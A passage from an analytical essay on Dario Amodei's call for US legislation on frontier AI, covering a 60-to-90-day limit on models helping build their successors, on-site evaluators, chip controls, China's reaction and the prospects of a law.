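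The objection is much stronger against a law that binds all American companies and no Chinese ones. In Gan's illustrative simulations, a rule that made only the leader do its research with older models could turn out worse than a race. That rule was stricter than anything Amodei proposes, but the problem is real. Amodei would restrain China by other means. Zvi lists three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that Amodei supports, and Amodei also wants better protection against theft and distillation.

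That answer makes a joint slowdown harder to reach. Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei's first essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. A leader may be right to protect its lead before slowing down, but a follower that sees only those protective measures will find it hard to believe that the leader will slow down.

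### Why Amodei asks for a law

In September Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards while governments worked on laws, because laws take time. By November he was asking Congress to act on five points. Companies would have to assess risks before training new frontier models or using them internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside the companies. He also asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement and measures to control the general pace of development.

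The limit he proposes is a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a new model may help build its successor. A company that finished a frontier model every seven weeks would always have a newer model than the one its researchers were allowed to use.

Amodei wants a law because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Tech Trenches uses this sentence to criticize Anthropic's own 14-day rule, which is self-regulation by a large tech company. Amodei could agree with that and still think the rule is better than nothing.

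In its scaling policy, Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if other developers don't, because a careless rival could take the lead. A law would remove most of that worry within the United States. In Gan's model of three companies, a common rule also works better than restraint by one of them. Legislation would also apply to companies that don't want to take part. Zvi expects that some of these, such as xAI and Meta, could easily satisfy the letter of a reporting requirement if they chose to.

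Even the voluntary route leads through Washington, because, as Infobae notes, Amodei's plan for a common limit on progress requires an antitrust exemption.

A domestic law has a practical advantage over a treaty because regulators can send someone inside a data centre. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. An evaluator working on site could tell the difference, but in China that access would first have to be negotiated.

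The prospects for such a law were poor at the end of November. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. In January, before any vote, Anthropic has to judge whether six weeks were enough. If they weren't, it will have to either start the run anyway or give up more of its lead, with no law to hold its competitors back.
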